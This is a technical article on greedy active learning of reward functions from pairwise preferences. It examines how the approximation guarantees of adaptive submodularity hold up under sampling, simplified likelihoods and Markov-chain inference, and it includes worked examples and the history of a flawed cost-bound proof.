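# Do approximation guarantees for greedy active learning survive approximate inference in practice?

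## Learning a reward function by choosing which questions to ask

Reward learning means trying to infer what a person wants a machine to do from evidence that person supplies. The goal is to learn a reward function, a rule that gives each possible behaviour a number, with higher numbers for behaviour the person likes better. A robot can then search for behaviour that scores well. Reward functions are hard to write by hand when a task has competing aims (a car should be quick, but not so quick that it frightens its passenger), so researchers try to infer them from people instead. In active learning, the learner also chooses which question to ask next, based on the person's answers so far.

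Some theorems show that choosing questions greedily, without planning ahead, works nearly as well as the best possible strategy. They assume that the learner computes its beliefs exactly, always finds the best next question, and knows how a person's answers relate to what the person wants. Working systems only approximate these conditions, and it is not obvious how much of the guarantee remains.

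A demonstration would be the most direct evidence, but people often cannot give a good one. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, mention robot arms with many joints and aggressive driving manoeuvres, and add that people also struggle to give a movement a numerical score. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, notes that the regular users of a lower-body exoskeleton have paralysis and cannot show it the gait they would like. Skilled demonstrators can mislead too, since some research suggests that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. But nearly everyone can watch two movements and say which is better, and the systems discussed here mostly rely on such comparisons.

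When a system learns a reward function from comparisons, it matters a good deal which questions it asks. An answer to a two-way question conveys at most one bit, as Bıyık notes, whereas a demonstration includes an action at every time step. Comparisons also take time, because the person has to watch both options and then wait while the system works out what to ask next. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, recall that participants in an earlier user study raised concerns about this wait. Stopping early risks leaving errors in the learned reward, and *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) warns that such errors can have highly undesirable consequences.

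### Hypotheses, answers and beliefs

Most of this work uses a linear reward,

R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ).

Here ξ is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one stretch of behaviour. φ(ξ) is a short list of features, which are measurements the designer chose in advance, and w holds one unknown weight per feature. For a simulated lunar lander, Bıyık uses the craft's average distance from the landing pad, its angle, its velocity and its final distance from the pad. A hypothesis is one candidate setting of the weights, and a query is a question put to the person, here "do you prefer trajectory A or trajectory B?"

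Real answers are noisy, so the learner needs a choice model: the probability of each answer given the person's true reward function. The usual one is logistic, and statisticians know it as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·ψ)), where ψ = φ(A) − φ(B).

In the model, the probability that a passenger picks one drive over another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Suppose each drive has two features, the car's speed and its closeness to the nearest other car, both in arbitrary units. A careful passenger might weight these 0.6 and −0.8. Drive A has speed 2 and closeness 0.5, so its reward is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. Drive B has speed 1 and closeness 1, so its reward is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that this passenger picks A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73.

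Bıyık also multiplies the rewards by a "rationality coefficient" that sets how reliable the person is. At a coefficient of 5 the same passenger would pick A more than 99% of the time, and at 0 the passenger would choose at random. Doubling every weight in w doesn't change how the person ranks trajectories, which is why Bıyık and colleagues restrict w to length one or less. Under the logistic formula, however, it makes the predicted answers more consistent, just as doubling the coefficient would. Capping the length of w and fixing the coefficient is therefore an assumption about how noisy people can be.

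The learner starts from a prior, the probabilities it gives to the hypotheses before any answers. When an answer arrives, each hypothesis has a likelihood, the probability that the choice model gives to that answer if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × P(answer 1 | w) × P(answer 2 | w) × …

The posterior is what the learner believes after the answers so far. Multiplying this way is valid only if each answer depends on just the current question and the person's weights, not on earlier questions. Bıyık states this as an assumption.

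The same arithmetic shows why some queries are more informative than others. Suppose the learner considers two hypotheses equally likely: the careful passenger above, and a hurried one with weights 1 and 0, who cares only about speed. For the hurried passenger, drive A beats drive B by 2 − 1 = 1, the same margin as for the careful one. Both hypotheses predict "A" with probability 0.73, so either answer leaves the posterior at fifty-fifty. If the choice is instead between drive C (speed 2, closeness 2) and drive D (speed 1, closeness 0), the hurried passenger picks C with probability 0.73 and the careful one with probability 0.27. If the person picks C, the probability of the hurried hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.73. Even this query yields only about 0.16 of a bit, because the modelled answers are so noisy.

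### Eight hypotheses, three questions

The value of choosing questions well is easiest to see without noise, so suppose that the person always picks the option with the higher reward. Suppose also that there are eight equally likely weightings, numbered from 1 (the most hurried) to 8 (the most careful) by how much speed a person with that weighting would give up for more room. A comparison between a faster, closer drive and a slower, roomier one splits this list in two. The person will choose the faster drive if their weighting is below the split and the roomier one otherwise. The system can put the split anywhere in the list by adjusting how much faster and closer the first drive is.

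It first cuts between 4 and 5. If the true weighting is 6, the person picks the roomier drive and hypotheses 5 to 8 remain. A cut between 6 and 7 leaves 5 and 6, and a cut between those two identifies 6. Three queries are enough whichever hypothesis is true. Two are not always enough, because two answers to two-way questions can distinguish only four cases. In general, guaranteeing identification of the true hypothesis among N takes at least log₂ N queries, as Nowak (2009) observes in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*. A system that rules out one hypothesis at a time, starting with a cut between 1 and 2, then between 2 and 3, may need seven queries and averages about 4.4. With a million hypotheses, the worst case is 20 queries for halving and 999,999 for going one at a time.

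Both procedures are questioning policies, which are rules for picking the next query based on the answers so far. A policy can be drawn as a tree, with a query at each fork, an answer on each branch and an identified hypothesis at each tip. Greedy selection produces the halving policy. It always asks the query with the largest marginal gain, which is the expected increase in some objective from asking that query, given the answers so far, and it looks no further ahead. Suppose the objective is the number of hypotheses ruled out. The middle cut always rules out four, while the cut between 1 and 2 rules out seven with probability 1/8 and one with probability 7/8, or 1.75 on average. Greedy selection therefore takes the middle cut, then repeats the calculation for the remaining hypotheses. Nowak studies this rule under the name generalized binary search.

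### Why systems settle for the greedy rule

The eight hypotheses are an unusually easy case because there is always a query that halves them. Nowak attributes this to their order along a line. With more features, there may be no such order, and an even split may not exist. The query that looks best now can then leave poor queries for later.

A small example shows that greedy selection can be suboptimal. There are the same eight hypotheses, but the system can show only seven comparisons. Three of them split the list after hypothesis 3, 4 or 5, and the other four separate hypothesis 1, 3, 6 or 7 from all the rest (three features are enough to make such queries possible). Greedy selection begins with the cut after 4, the only even split. Each half then holds four hypotheses, which the remaining queries can only separate one at a time, and the policy averages 3.25 queries. Beginning with the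 cut after 3 leaves a group of three and a group of five. The cut after 5 then splits the group of five into two and three, and the average falls to 3.125.

Greedy selection loses little here, but finding the better first query requires looking ahead, which takes far more computation. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) uses 500,000 candidate pairs of trajectories. Scoring them all for three rounds of greedy selection takes 1.5 million evaluations. An exhaustive search three queries deep takes about 5 × 10¹⁷, because it has to consider every second query after each possible first answer and every third query after each possible second answer. Nowak reports that Hyafil and Rivest proved that finding the best tree is NP-complete in general, so no known method has a running time that stays manageable as the problem grows, and most computer scientists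 doubt that one exists. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) shows that for adaptive selection problems in general, even finding a good approximation is computationally intractable under standard assumptions.

People therefore use greedy selection, and the question is how much worse it can be than the best possible policy. Dasgupta (2004), in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, compared the two by the number of queries each needs. Golovin and Krause base their comparison on adaptive submodularity, the property that a query's marginal gain never rises as more answers come in.

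### What a working system does at each step

A real system repeats five steps until it stops asking questions, then takes a sixth. The theory idealises all six.

| Step | What the theory assumes | What practice does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Represent the posterior | The learner has the right prior and an exact probability for every hypothesis on a finite list. | Weights vary continuously, so the learner keeps posterior samples, a finite set of hypotheses drawn from the posterior (1,000 of them for Bıyık and Sadigh). |
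| Score queries | The learner knows each query's marginal gain exactly, or within a stated error. | It averages over the samples and gets an estimate. |
| Search for the best query | The learner finds the top-scoring query, or one within a known factor of it. | It runs a local optimiser over continuous trajectories, or takes the best of a large random pool. |
| Get an answer | The answer is noise-free, or follows a choice model that the learner knows. | A person answers, and the designer picks the choice model and often its noise level too. |
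| Update | The learner applies Bayes' rule with the true likelihood. | It may use a simplified likelihood, and it draws new samples. |
| Use the learned reward | Success means ruling out hypotheses, or identifying the true one in few queries. | The system plans with an estimate such as the average of the samples, and success means behaviour that the person likes. |

To speed up sampling, Bıyık and Sadigh replace the logistic likelihood with a simpler one, min(1, exp(w·ψ)), when the person picks A, and flip the sign of w·ψ when the person picks B. Any hypothesis that assigns the chosen option a higher reward then gets a likelihood of 1, however large the difference. If the person picks A, the logistic model gives a likelihood of 0.95 to a hypothesis that puts A's reward 3 units above B's, and 0.73 to one that puts it 1 unit above. The simplified formula gives both a likelihood of 1, so the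 answer no longer helps to tell them apart.

Waiting time leads to another departure. Drawing new samples and searching again after each answer is slow, so Bıyık and Sadigh select ten queries at once and update only after all ten are answered. They therefore choose nine of the ten without knowing the answer to the previous query, whereas a policy in the sense used above would have waited for it.

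Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge the gap between the table's two columns. They prove that their method converges, as measured by volume removal, an objective that rewards queries expected to remove much of the unnormalised probability mass over hypotheses. The theorem's conditions set aside errors from sampling trajectories, sampling weights, simplifying the likelihood and using an optimiser that may stop at a local optimum. They also require people to answer as the logistic model predicts. These conditions correspond to the first five rows of the table. The sixth does not come up because the theorem bounds only the volume removed, not how the robot then behaves.

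## What the theorems promise when every step is exact

Suppose that everything in the table's middle column holds and that answers are noise-free. Theorems then bound how much greedy selection achieves with a fixed number of queries, and how many queries it needs to reach a target. The first, the fixed-budget theorem, has stood since 2010. The second, the cost theorem, originally had a faulty proof. A repair turned out to be false for queries of unequal cost, and a later proof is sound but has a larger constant.

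### Gains that never grow

Golovin and Krause write Δ(e | ψ) for the marginal gain of a query e after the answers ψ. (In the logistic formula above, ψ was a difference in features. In this section it is the record of queries asked and answers received.) Let f(S, h) be the value of the objective once the learner has asked the set of queries S, if h is the true hypothesis. Then

Δ(e | ψ) = E[ f(S ∪ {e}, h) − f(S, h) | ψ ],

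where S is the set of queries in ψ, and the expectation averages over hypotheses according to their posterior probabilities.

An objective is adaptive monotone if Δ(e | ψ) is never negative, so that asking another query never lowers the objective on average. It is adaptive submodular if Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′) whenever ψ′ contains all the answers in ψ and e is a query not in ψ′. This inequality must hold for all possible records, however unlikely their answers. Because the posterior depends on the prior, an objective can be adaptive submodular under one prior but not under another.

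The eight hypotheses show how this works. Let the objective be the prior probability of the hypotheses ruled out so far. Suppose a query would split the remaining hypotheses into a group with total prior probability a and a group with total b. The truth lies in the first group with probability a/(a+b), and the answer then removes b. With probability b/(a+b) it removes a. So

Δ = 2ab/(a+b).

Suppose the true weighting is 6. At the start, the cut between 5 and 6 separates five hypotheses from three and would remove 2·5·3/8 = 3.75 of them on average. After the first answer leaves only 5 to 8, the same cut separates one hypothesis from three and would remove 1.5 on average. Once only 5 and 6 are left, it would remove 1. If the first answer had left 1 to 4 instead, the cut would have separated nothing and its gain would have been zero.

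The gain, 2ab/(a+b), can't go up because a noise-free answer can only delete hypotheses, so a and b can only shrink. Its derivative with respect to a is 2b²/(a+b)², which is never negative, and the same holds for b. Golovin and Krause prove this for queries with any number of possible answers. The argument needs noise-free answers, since answers from a person who sometimes makes mistakes never rule a hypothesis out completely.

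The gain falls when measured as an amount of prior probability, but it can rise when measured as a share of the probability that remains. By the second measure, the gain of the cut between 5 and 6 falls from 47% to 38% and then rises to 50%.

Diminishing gains also save computation, which is useful when a person is waiting for the next question. A query's score from an earlier round is an upper limit on its score now, so the learner can skip any query whose old score is below the best new one. Golovin and Krause tested this on a different problem, choosing which of 357 traffic sensors on a Californian highway to read when sensors sometimes fail. Skipping queries this way cut the number of evaluations by a factor of 30 to 38.

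### With a fixed number of queries

Let f_avg be the expected value of the objective, averaged over the prior. For an objective that is adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular, Golovin and Krause prove that

f_avg(greedy, ℓ queries) > (1 − e^(−ℓ/k)) × f_avg(any policy, k queries).

Greedy selection gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected value of the best policy that uses the same number of queries. The guarantee rises to 86% if greedy selection can use twice as many queries as the best policy, and to 95% if it can use three times as many. A weaker guarantee covers learners that only come close to the best query at each step.

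The proof is short. Let gᵢ be the shortfall after i greedy queries, meaning the best k-query policy's expected value minus greedy's. Now imagine a learner that asks i greedy queries and then runs the best policy from the beginning, ignoring everything it has learned. Because the objective is adaptive monotone, this learner ends up at least as well off as the best policy alone. The best policy's k queries must therefore add at least gᵢ between them. Adaptive submodularity means that each of them adds no more, on average, than it would if the learner asked it right away, and the greedy choice is the best query to ask right away. So the next greedy query must add at least gᵢ/k, which gives

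gᵢ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 1/k) gᵢ.

After k queries the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of what it was at the start, which is always below 1/e. For three queries it is at most about 30%, so greedy gets at least 70% of the optimal value. No general theorem can do much better. Golovin and Krause cite a 1998 result by Feige that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, even in problems with no uncertainty, unless P = NP.

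A 63 per cent guarantee is weak when the aim is to identify one hypothesis. With a million equally likely hypotheses in order along a line, the best policy rules out all but one in 20 queries. The fixed-budget theorem guarantees only that greedy selection leaves no more than about 368,000 after those 20 queries, whereas two even cuts would leave 250,000. Greedy selection actually halves the list every time, so it matches the best policy here, but that doesn't follow from the theorem. Each further 20 queries divides the maximum shortfall from the best policy by e, so guaranteeing a shortfall of less than one hypothesis takes about 20 × ln(1,000,000), or 276 queries.

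A learner can compute a more useful bound while it runs. Golovin and Krause show that no policy can add more in its next k queries than the sum of the k largest marginal gains available now. In the eight-hypothesis example, a learner with one query left and only hypotheses 5 and 6 remaining can calculate that no query would remove more than one hypothesis, so a query that separates them is optimal. In the sensor experiments, such bounds were tighter than the general 63%.

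Another guarantee covers a learner that may have to stop at any moment. If the loss is the shortfall from the maximum value, summed over every step, the greedy policy's expected loss is at most four times that of the best policy.

These guarantees are for an average over the prior, so a learner can do badly for a person whose weighting has low probability under the prior without changing the average much. The benchmark is the best policy that uses the same prior and the same pool of queries. If the pool contains only unhelpful comparisons, greedy selection can be close to that benchmark and still learn very little. The theorems also cover only the stated objective, here removed probability. A learner may have ruled out most hypotheses while the remaining ones still disagree about what the robot should do.

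The theorems also don't compare greedy selection with asking at random. In the eight-hypothesis example, halving takes three queries. A learner that picks at random among the cuts that still divide the remaining hypotheses averages 3.44, and one that works through all seven cuts in random order until it has its answer averages 5. With a million hypotheses, halving takes about 20 queries and random choice among the useful cuts takes about 27. So a method can be provably close to the best and still beat a sensible random baseline by only a modest margin.

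### The cost of reaching a target

The cost theorem bounds the expected number of queries needed to reach a fixed target. Let Q be the target value of the objective, which must be reachable whichever hypothesis is true. Let η be a gap such that any objective value above Q − η equals Q. Hellerstein and Kletenik (2018) describe η as a scaling factor, since only the ratio Q/η affects the bound. For N equally likely hypotheses and the removed-probability objective, identifying the true hypothesis means reaching Q = 1 − 1/N. The smallest gap is η = 1/N, so Q/η = N − 1.

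In 2010 Golovin and Krause claimed a logarithmic bound for identifying a hypothesis, and their 2011 journal article extended it to adaptive submodular objectives in general:

expected cost of greedy ≤ (1 + ln(Q/η)) × expected cost of the best policy.

Queries may take different amounts of effort, for instance because some videos are longer. Greedy selection then picks the query with the largest marginal gain per unit of effort. With eight hypotheses the factor is 1 + ln 7, or 2.9. The best policy needs three queries, so the bound is almost nine, though there are only seven cuts to ask about.

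The proof had a gap that nobody pointed out in print until Nan and Saligrama's *Comments on the proof of adaptive submodular function minimization* (2017). They found it through a theorem about diagnosing patients quickly, which relied on the same argument. Their counterexample has five equally likely patients, each with a different disease, and three tests. Greedy selection first chooses the test that separates patients 1, 2 and 3 from 4 and 5. Within the group of three, a second test identifies patient 2, and the third distinguishes 1 from 3.

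Golovin and Krause choose a threshold for the objective and find, for each patient, the last point in the tree of tests at which the expected value is still below it. Their proof assumes that the groups at these points never overlap. Nan and Saligrama set the threshold at 0.92. The group {1, 2, 3} has an expected value of 0.68, {1, 3} has 0.88, and patient 2 alone has 1. The last point below the threshold is therefore {1, 2, 3} for patient 2 and {1, 3} for patients 1 and 3. Patients 1 and 3 appear in both groups, so the proof counts their costs twice. This turns an equation the proof needs into an inequality in the wrong direction.

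This invalidated the proof but did not show that the bound was false. Golovin and Krause acknowledged the flaw in a 2017 version of their paper and replaced the factor with its square, (1 + ln(Q/η))². They left open whether the original factor was correct. The original theorem already required that no individual answer lower the expected value of the objective. The new version also requires "strong adaptive submodularity". This condition holds the learner's beliefs fixed at those it has after a record of answers, and requires that a new query add at least as much to any subset of the queries in that record as to all of them. Removed probability meets both conditions when the hypotheses are equally likely.

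Other researchers then brought the bound back to a single logarithm. Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni (2021) proved a factor of 1 + ln(nQc/η), where n is the number of available queries and c is the largest cost of any query. Cui and Nagarajan, in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, proved a factor of 4(1 + ln(Q/η)), which does not depend on n or c. Both results apply to the greedy rule that Golovin and Krause studied, but Cui and Nagarajan require the objective's value to depend only on the answers received, which is slightly narrower than the original definition.

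A fuller paper of the same title by Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022) shows where the 4 comes from. If we plot the probability that a policy is still running against the total cost so far, the area under the curve is the policy's expected cost. In the proof, each greedy query's score is its expected gain per unit of cost, divided by the remaining distance to Q. Over a whole run, these scores add up to at most L = 1 + ln(Q/η).

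Now pick any number β greater than 1. If greedy is often still running at time t, in cases where the best policy would have finished by time t/(βL), then some available query must have a high score, and greedy will choose it. That can't go on for long without exceeding the total of L. Working this through gives

(β − 1) × cost of greedy ≤ β²L × cost of the best policy.

The ratio β²/(β − 1) is smallest at β = 2, where it equals 4.

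*Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) showed that the 4 can't be reduced to 1. Its example has four hidden coins, each of which independently shows 1 with probability 1 − p. The aim is to see a 1 at the lowest expected cost. Query a returns 1 if coin 1 or coin 2 shows 1, query b does the same for coins 3 and 4, and query c for coins 1 and 3. Queries a, b and c each cost 1 unit. Query d always returns 1 but costs 1/(1 − p).

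The best policy uses query a, then b, and uses d only if both fail, so it checks all four coins without overlap. At the start, a, b and c look equally good. A tiny change in the costs can make greedy begin with c, which overlaps with both a and b. If c fails, greedy still needs a and b to check the remaining two coins. With p = 0.7221, query d has a cost of about 3.6. The average total cost is then about 2.50 for the best policy and 2.88 for greedy, which is 15% higher. Harris and Nagarajan used a computer search to find a larger problem of the same kind in which greedy's average cost is at least 1.3 times the optimum.

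Even this small loss of 15 per cent refutes both the original bound and the 2017 repair, at least in the form that allows unequal costs. Q and η are both 1 in these problems, so the logarithm is zero, the original factor and its square both equal 1, and either bound would require greedy selection to be optimal. The example does not contradict the 2017 bound for queries that all cost the same, because it depends on the expensive query d. Harris and Nagarajan also note that the original factor is correct when the results of different queries are independent. That result does not apply to reward learning, where all the answers depend on the same hidden weights.

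### Identification bounds that never used the faulty proof

Logarithmic bounds for noise-free generalised binary search, which chooses the query that comes closest to halving the remaining probability, predate the definition of adaptive submodularity. Golovin and Krause credit Kosaraju and colleagues (1999) and Dasgupta (2004) with proofs that the expected number of queries is within a constant times ln(1/p_min) of the optimum, where p_min is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. Guillory and Bilmes (2009) extended this to queries with more than two answers and to unequal costs. None of these results depended on the faulty argument in the 2010 paper, which had offered a smaller constant and a single framework for many problems. When that proof failed, the smaller constant was lost, but the logarithmic guarantee for identification still held.

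Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a factor of this size is close to the best an efficient method can guarantee. Golovin and Krause point out that earlier hardness results together rule out a factor much below half of ln(1/p_min) for such methods.

The following table gives the factors for N equally likely hypotheses and queries of equal cost. The values for the bound that depends on pool size use N − 1 queries, the number of cuts along a line.

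| Factor | Source | Standing | N = 8 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 ln N | Guillory and Bilmes, 2009 | Proved | 25 | 166 |
| 1 + ln(N − 1) | Golovin and Krause, 2010 | Faulty proof; general form with unequal costs is false | 2.9 | 14.8 |
| (1 + ln(N − 1))² | Golovin and Krause, 2017 | General form with unequal costs is false | 8.7 | 219 |
| 1 + ln(n(N − 1)) | Esfandiari and colleagues, 2021 | Proved | 4.9 | 28.6 |
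| 4(1 + ln(N − 1)) | Cui and Nagarajan | Proved | 11.8 | 59.3 |

The newest bound, from Cui and Nagarajan, isn't the smallest in either column. When all queries cost the same, the bound from Esfandiari and colleagues is lower unless the number of queries in the pool exceeds about 20 times the cube of the number of hypotheses. Cui and Nagarajan's bound is lower when some queries cost vastly more than others.

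Greedy selection usually performs far better than any of the proved factors guarantee. In the previous section's example with only seven comparisons, it averaged 3.25 queries against 3.125, a ratio of 1.04. Al-Thani and colleagues tested it on identifying toxins by asking about symptoms, using a database of 415 toxins and 79 symptoms. They filled in unknown symptoms at random and removed toxins that had become indistinguishable, which left about 400. Greedy selection came within 0.03% of a limit that no policy can beat, while Cui and Nagarajan's factor at that size is 28. When they kept only 15 randomly chosen symptoms, to make even splits harder to find, it was still within 4% of the limit. These problems were noise-free and the calculations exact, but the results suggest that the logarithmic factor reflects awkward cases more than ordinary performance.

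Unequal priors weaken the guarantee. If one of eight hypotheses has a probability of one in a billion, ln(1/p_min) is 20.7, even though distinguishing eight hypotheses never takes more than seven useful queries. Kosaraju and colleagues showed that raising very small probabilities to a floor before running the greedy rule makes the factor grow with ln N for any prior. Cui and Nagarajan's theorem doesn't cover unequal priors, because Golovin and Krause's objective for them depends on the probability of the true hypothesis, and the answers may not yet have revealed which hypothesis is true.

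Reward weights vary continuously, and no finite number of two-way answers can single out one point from a continuum. These identification bounds therefore apply only if the designer restricts the weights to a finite list. That list can be a fine grid, because Cui and Nagarajan's factor grows only logarithmically with the number of settings if they are equally likely. For the lunar lander's four weights, a grid with 100 levels for each has 100 million settings, and the factor is about 78.

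### Objectives without the property

Without adaptive submodularity, no efficient method has a comparable guarantee. Golovin and Krause prove that, with n available queries and any ε above zero, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to come within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the best policy, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. For small ε, that factor is almost as bad as n. The proof uses a treasure hunt in which the answers to groups of queries jointly encode the treasure's location. A learner that values each query only by its immediate gain has no reason to collect clues that are worthless on their own. The theorem concerns the worst case, so greedy selection may still do well on a particular objective that lacks adaptive submodularity.

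It is also easy to misjudge whether an objective is adaptive submodular. Golovin and Krause give the example of a score that counts "yes" answers from someone who is equally likely to say yes to everything or no to everything. The first query has an expected gain of 1/2. After one yes, every further query is certain to gain 1. Within each hypothesis, every query adds the same amount, but the expected gain doubles because one answer reveals what the others will be.

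Golovin and Krause made a mistake of this sort themselves, in a problem about marketing. A company gives free products to a few people, who may then persuade their friends to buy. In their 2010 paper, they claimed that the expected number of customers is adaptive submodular even under "myopic feedback", where the company sees only whether each recipient persuades their direct contacts. They later retracted the claim and published a counterexample.

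Suppose that person U always persuades V, and V persuades W with probability 0.99. Once U has the product, W will almost certainly get it too, so the expected gain from giving W a free one is only 0.01. If the company then also gives one to V, it learns whether V persuades W. If V fails, the gain from giving one to W rises to 1. The original claim holds if the company sees the whole chain of persuasion that each gift sets off. Golovin and Krause conjecture that greedy selection also stays within a constant factor of the best policy under myopic feedback.

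Information gain, the expected fall in the posterior's entropy (its uncertainty in bits), also lacks the property, even when answers are noise-free. In the eight-hypothesis example, the cut between 5 and 6 gains 0.95 bits at the start and 0.81 when 5 to 8 remain, but a full bit when only 5 and 6 are left. The theorems therefore don't apply to information gain directly. But for noise-free queries with two answers, information gain and removed probability are both highest for the query that splits the remaining probability most evenly. A learner that maximises information gain then asks the same queries as one that maximises removed probability, so the identification bounds cover it too.

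## Estimating each question's value from posterior samples

All of these theorems assume the marginal gains are known, but in practice a learner has to estimate them. The usual method is to draw posterior samples, treat each as the true hypothesis, compute how much a query would add in that case, and average the results. Some averages are too high and others too low, so the query with the highest estimate is sometimes not the best one. The resulting loss depends on how large the errors are relative to the gains, and on how well the samples represent the posterior.

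### Relative and absolute error

Golovin and Krause give two versions of the fixed-budget theorem that tolerate such mistakes. One is for α-approximate greedy selection, where every query has a marginal gain of at least 1/α of the largest available:

f_avg(greedy, ℓ queries) > (1 − e^(−ℓ/(αk))) × f_avg(any policy, k queries).

With equal budgets, the guaranteed fraction is 1 − e^(−1/α), which is 63% for α = 1, 39% for α = 2 and 22% for α = 4. The proof is nearly the same, but each query now closes at least 1/(αk) of the shortfall instead of 1/k. Asking α times as many queries restores the 63% guarantee.

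The other version is for a learner whose every query has a gain within ε of the largest:

f_avg(greedy, ℓ queries) ≥ (1 − e^(−ℓ/k)) × f_avg(any policy, k queries) − ℓε.

Twenty queries at ε = 0.01 can therefore lower the guarantee by 0.2, where the objective's maximum is 1. If the best policy nearly reaches that maximum in twenty queries, the guarantee drops from about 0.63 to 0.43. This estimate is slightly pessimistic because later queries partly make up for early mistakes. The shortfall now obeys gᵢ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 1/k)gᵢ + ε, and adding up the errors under this recurrence gives a loss of 0.13.

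### How many samples are enough

Hoeffding's inequality turns a number of samples into an error. For N independent values between 0 and 1, the probability that their average misses the true mean by more than t is at most 2e^(−2Nt²). Take the 1,000 samples and 500,000 candidate pairs that Bıyık and Sadigh use, and suppose (generously) that the samples are independent and come from the true posterior. For all 500,000 estimates to be within t with 99% probability, it is enough that each one fails with probability 2 × 10⁻⁸. That gives

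t = √(ln(10⁸) / 2,000) ≈ 0.096.

The learner may overrate the query it picks by this much and underrate the best one by the same amount, so ε is about 0.19. Over 20 queries, ℓε is 3.8. The bound subtracts this from a value no larger than 1, so it guarantees nothing. Reducing ε to 0.01 would take about 370,000 samples, because the error shrinks only as 1/√N. The size of the pool matters much less, since a thousand times as many candidates would need only 37% more samples for the same error.

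The relative version gives a better guarantee with the same samples. If some query evenly splits the probability mass that remains at the start of a round, it removes half of that mass, and the learner's choice removes at least 0.5 − 0.19 = 0.31 of it. So α is about 1.6, and the guaranteed fraction is 0.46 if such a query is available in every round.

This calculation assumes that the learner knows exactly how much posterior mass an answer would remove. In practice, it must also estimate this amount, which is the share of the posterior on the other side of the query. It can count the samples on each side and score the query by 2p(1 − p), where p is the share on one side. Each estimated share is then within 0.096 of the true share, and the smaller group under the chosen query is at most 0.19 below the smaller group under the best one. The table gives the guaranteed fraction for both exact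 and estimated mass, assuming the best query is equally good in every round.

| Smaller group under the best query | Gain of that query | Guarantee if removed amounts are exact | Guarantee if shares are estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 40% | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.18 | none | none |

The curve 2p(1 − p) is almost flat near an even split, so an error in p matters little there, but it is steep for lopsided queries, where the same error matters more. Once the best gain is smaller than ε, the learner can't reliably distinguish the best query from a useless one. A thousand perfect samples are therefore adequate when the pool contains a query that splits the posterior almost evenly, but they provide no guarantee when the best query separates only a tenth of the posterior from the rest.

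The figure of 3.8 above is also too high, because it counts an error of 0.19 of the full prior mass in every round. The 0.19 is an error in a share of the remaining mass, so it matters less as that mass shrinks. If each answer halved the mass, the errors over the whole run would total at most 0.38.

Cost theorems require relative error because the learner continues until it has ruled out every hypothesis but the true one, and the last gains are tiny. With two of a million equally likely hypotheses left, the query that separates them removes a millionth of the prior mass. A learner allowed an absolute error of one part in 100,000 could ask useless questions forever without exceeding that error. Golovin and Krause state their cost theorems only for relative error, and the factor α multiplies the whole bound. Fresh posterior samples help because they come only from the remaining hypotheses.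 With two left, about half the samples support each, so the query that separates them splits the samples about evenly.

### Samples from a Markov chain

Independent samples from the posterior are rarely available. The standard substitute is a Markov chain, a random walk over hypotheses in which each step depends only on the current position. At each step, the Metropolis method proposes a small random change to the weights. It accepts the change if the new weights have a higher posterior density. Otherwise it accepts with probability equal to the new density divided by the old, and keeps the current weights if it rejects the change. The method uses only this ratio, so it doesn't require calculating the constant that makes the posterior add up to one. In the long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

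A learner can run the sampler for only a limited time, so its early positions still reflect the starting point. The time this influence takes to fade is called the mixing time. Successive positions also resemble each other. If neighbouring draws have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation fades geometrically with distance, the variance of an average is (1 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 19 times what it would be for independent draws. A thousand draws then give an average about as precise as 53 independent draws would. Using 53 in the Hoeffding calculation, as a rough guide, widens the margin on each share from 0.096 to about 0.42, which is too wide to be useful. Keeping only every fiftieth position would nearly remove the correlation, but it would take fifty times the computation for the same number of draws.

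Mixing is slowest when the posterior has separate clusters, since a walk that takes small steps may take a very long time to cross between them. The linear reward model avoids this problem because its posterior is log-concave. A density is log-concave if its logarithm never curves upwards, as with a bell curve, so it can't have two peaks with a valley between them. A uniform prior over weights of length at most one is log-concave, and so are both the logistic likelihood and the simplified one that Bıyık and Sadigh use. The product of log-concave functions is also log-concave, so the posterior remains log-concave after any number of answers. If the reward function is a neural network, the posterior over its weights need not be log-concave.

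If answers are noise-free, hit-and-run sampling has a proved running time. An answer of "A" then means w·ψ > 0 (with ψ again the difference in features), which confines the weights to one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The weights consistent with several answers form a convex region. Hit-and-run sampling picks a random direction from the current point, finds where that line leaves the region at each end, and jumps to a random point between the two ends, so it can cross the whole region in one step. For d weights, it takes time of order d³/λ², ignoring logarithmic factors, to get within λ of the uniform distribution, meaning that no set's probability is off by more than λ.

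### A guarantee that includes the sampling

Gonen, Sabato and Shalev-Shwartz (2012), in *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces*, prove a guarantee that accounts for estimation error. A halfspace is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Their problem is the same as the noise-free linear model, with unlabelled examples corresponding to feature differences and labels to answers. The greedy rule picks the example that divides the surviving region most evenly by volume. Computing these volumes exactly is intractable when there are many weights, but a randomised algorithm can estimate them to any chosen accuracy.

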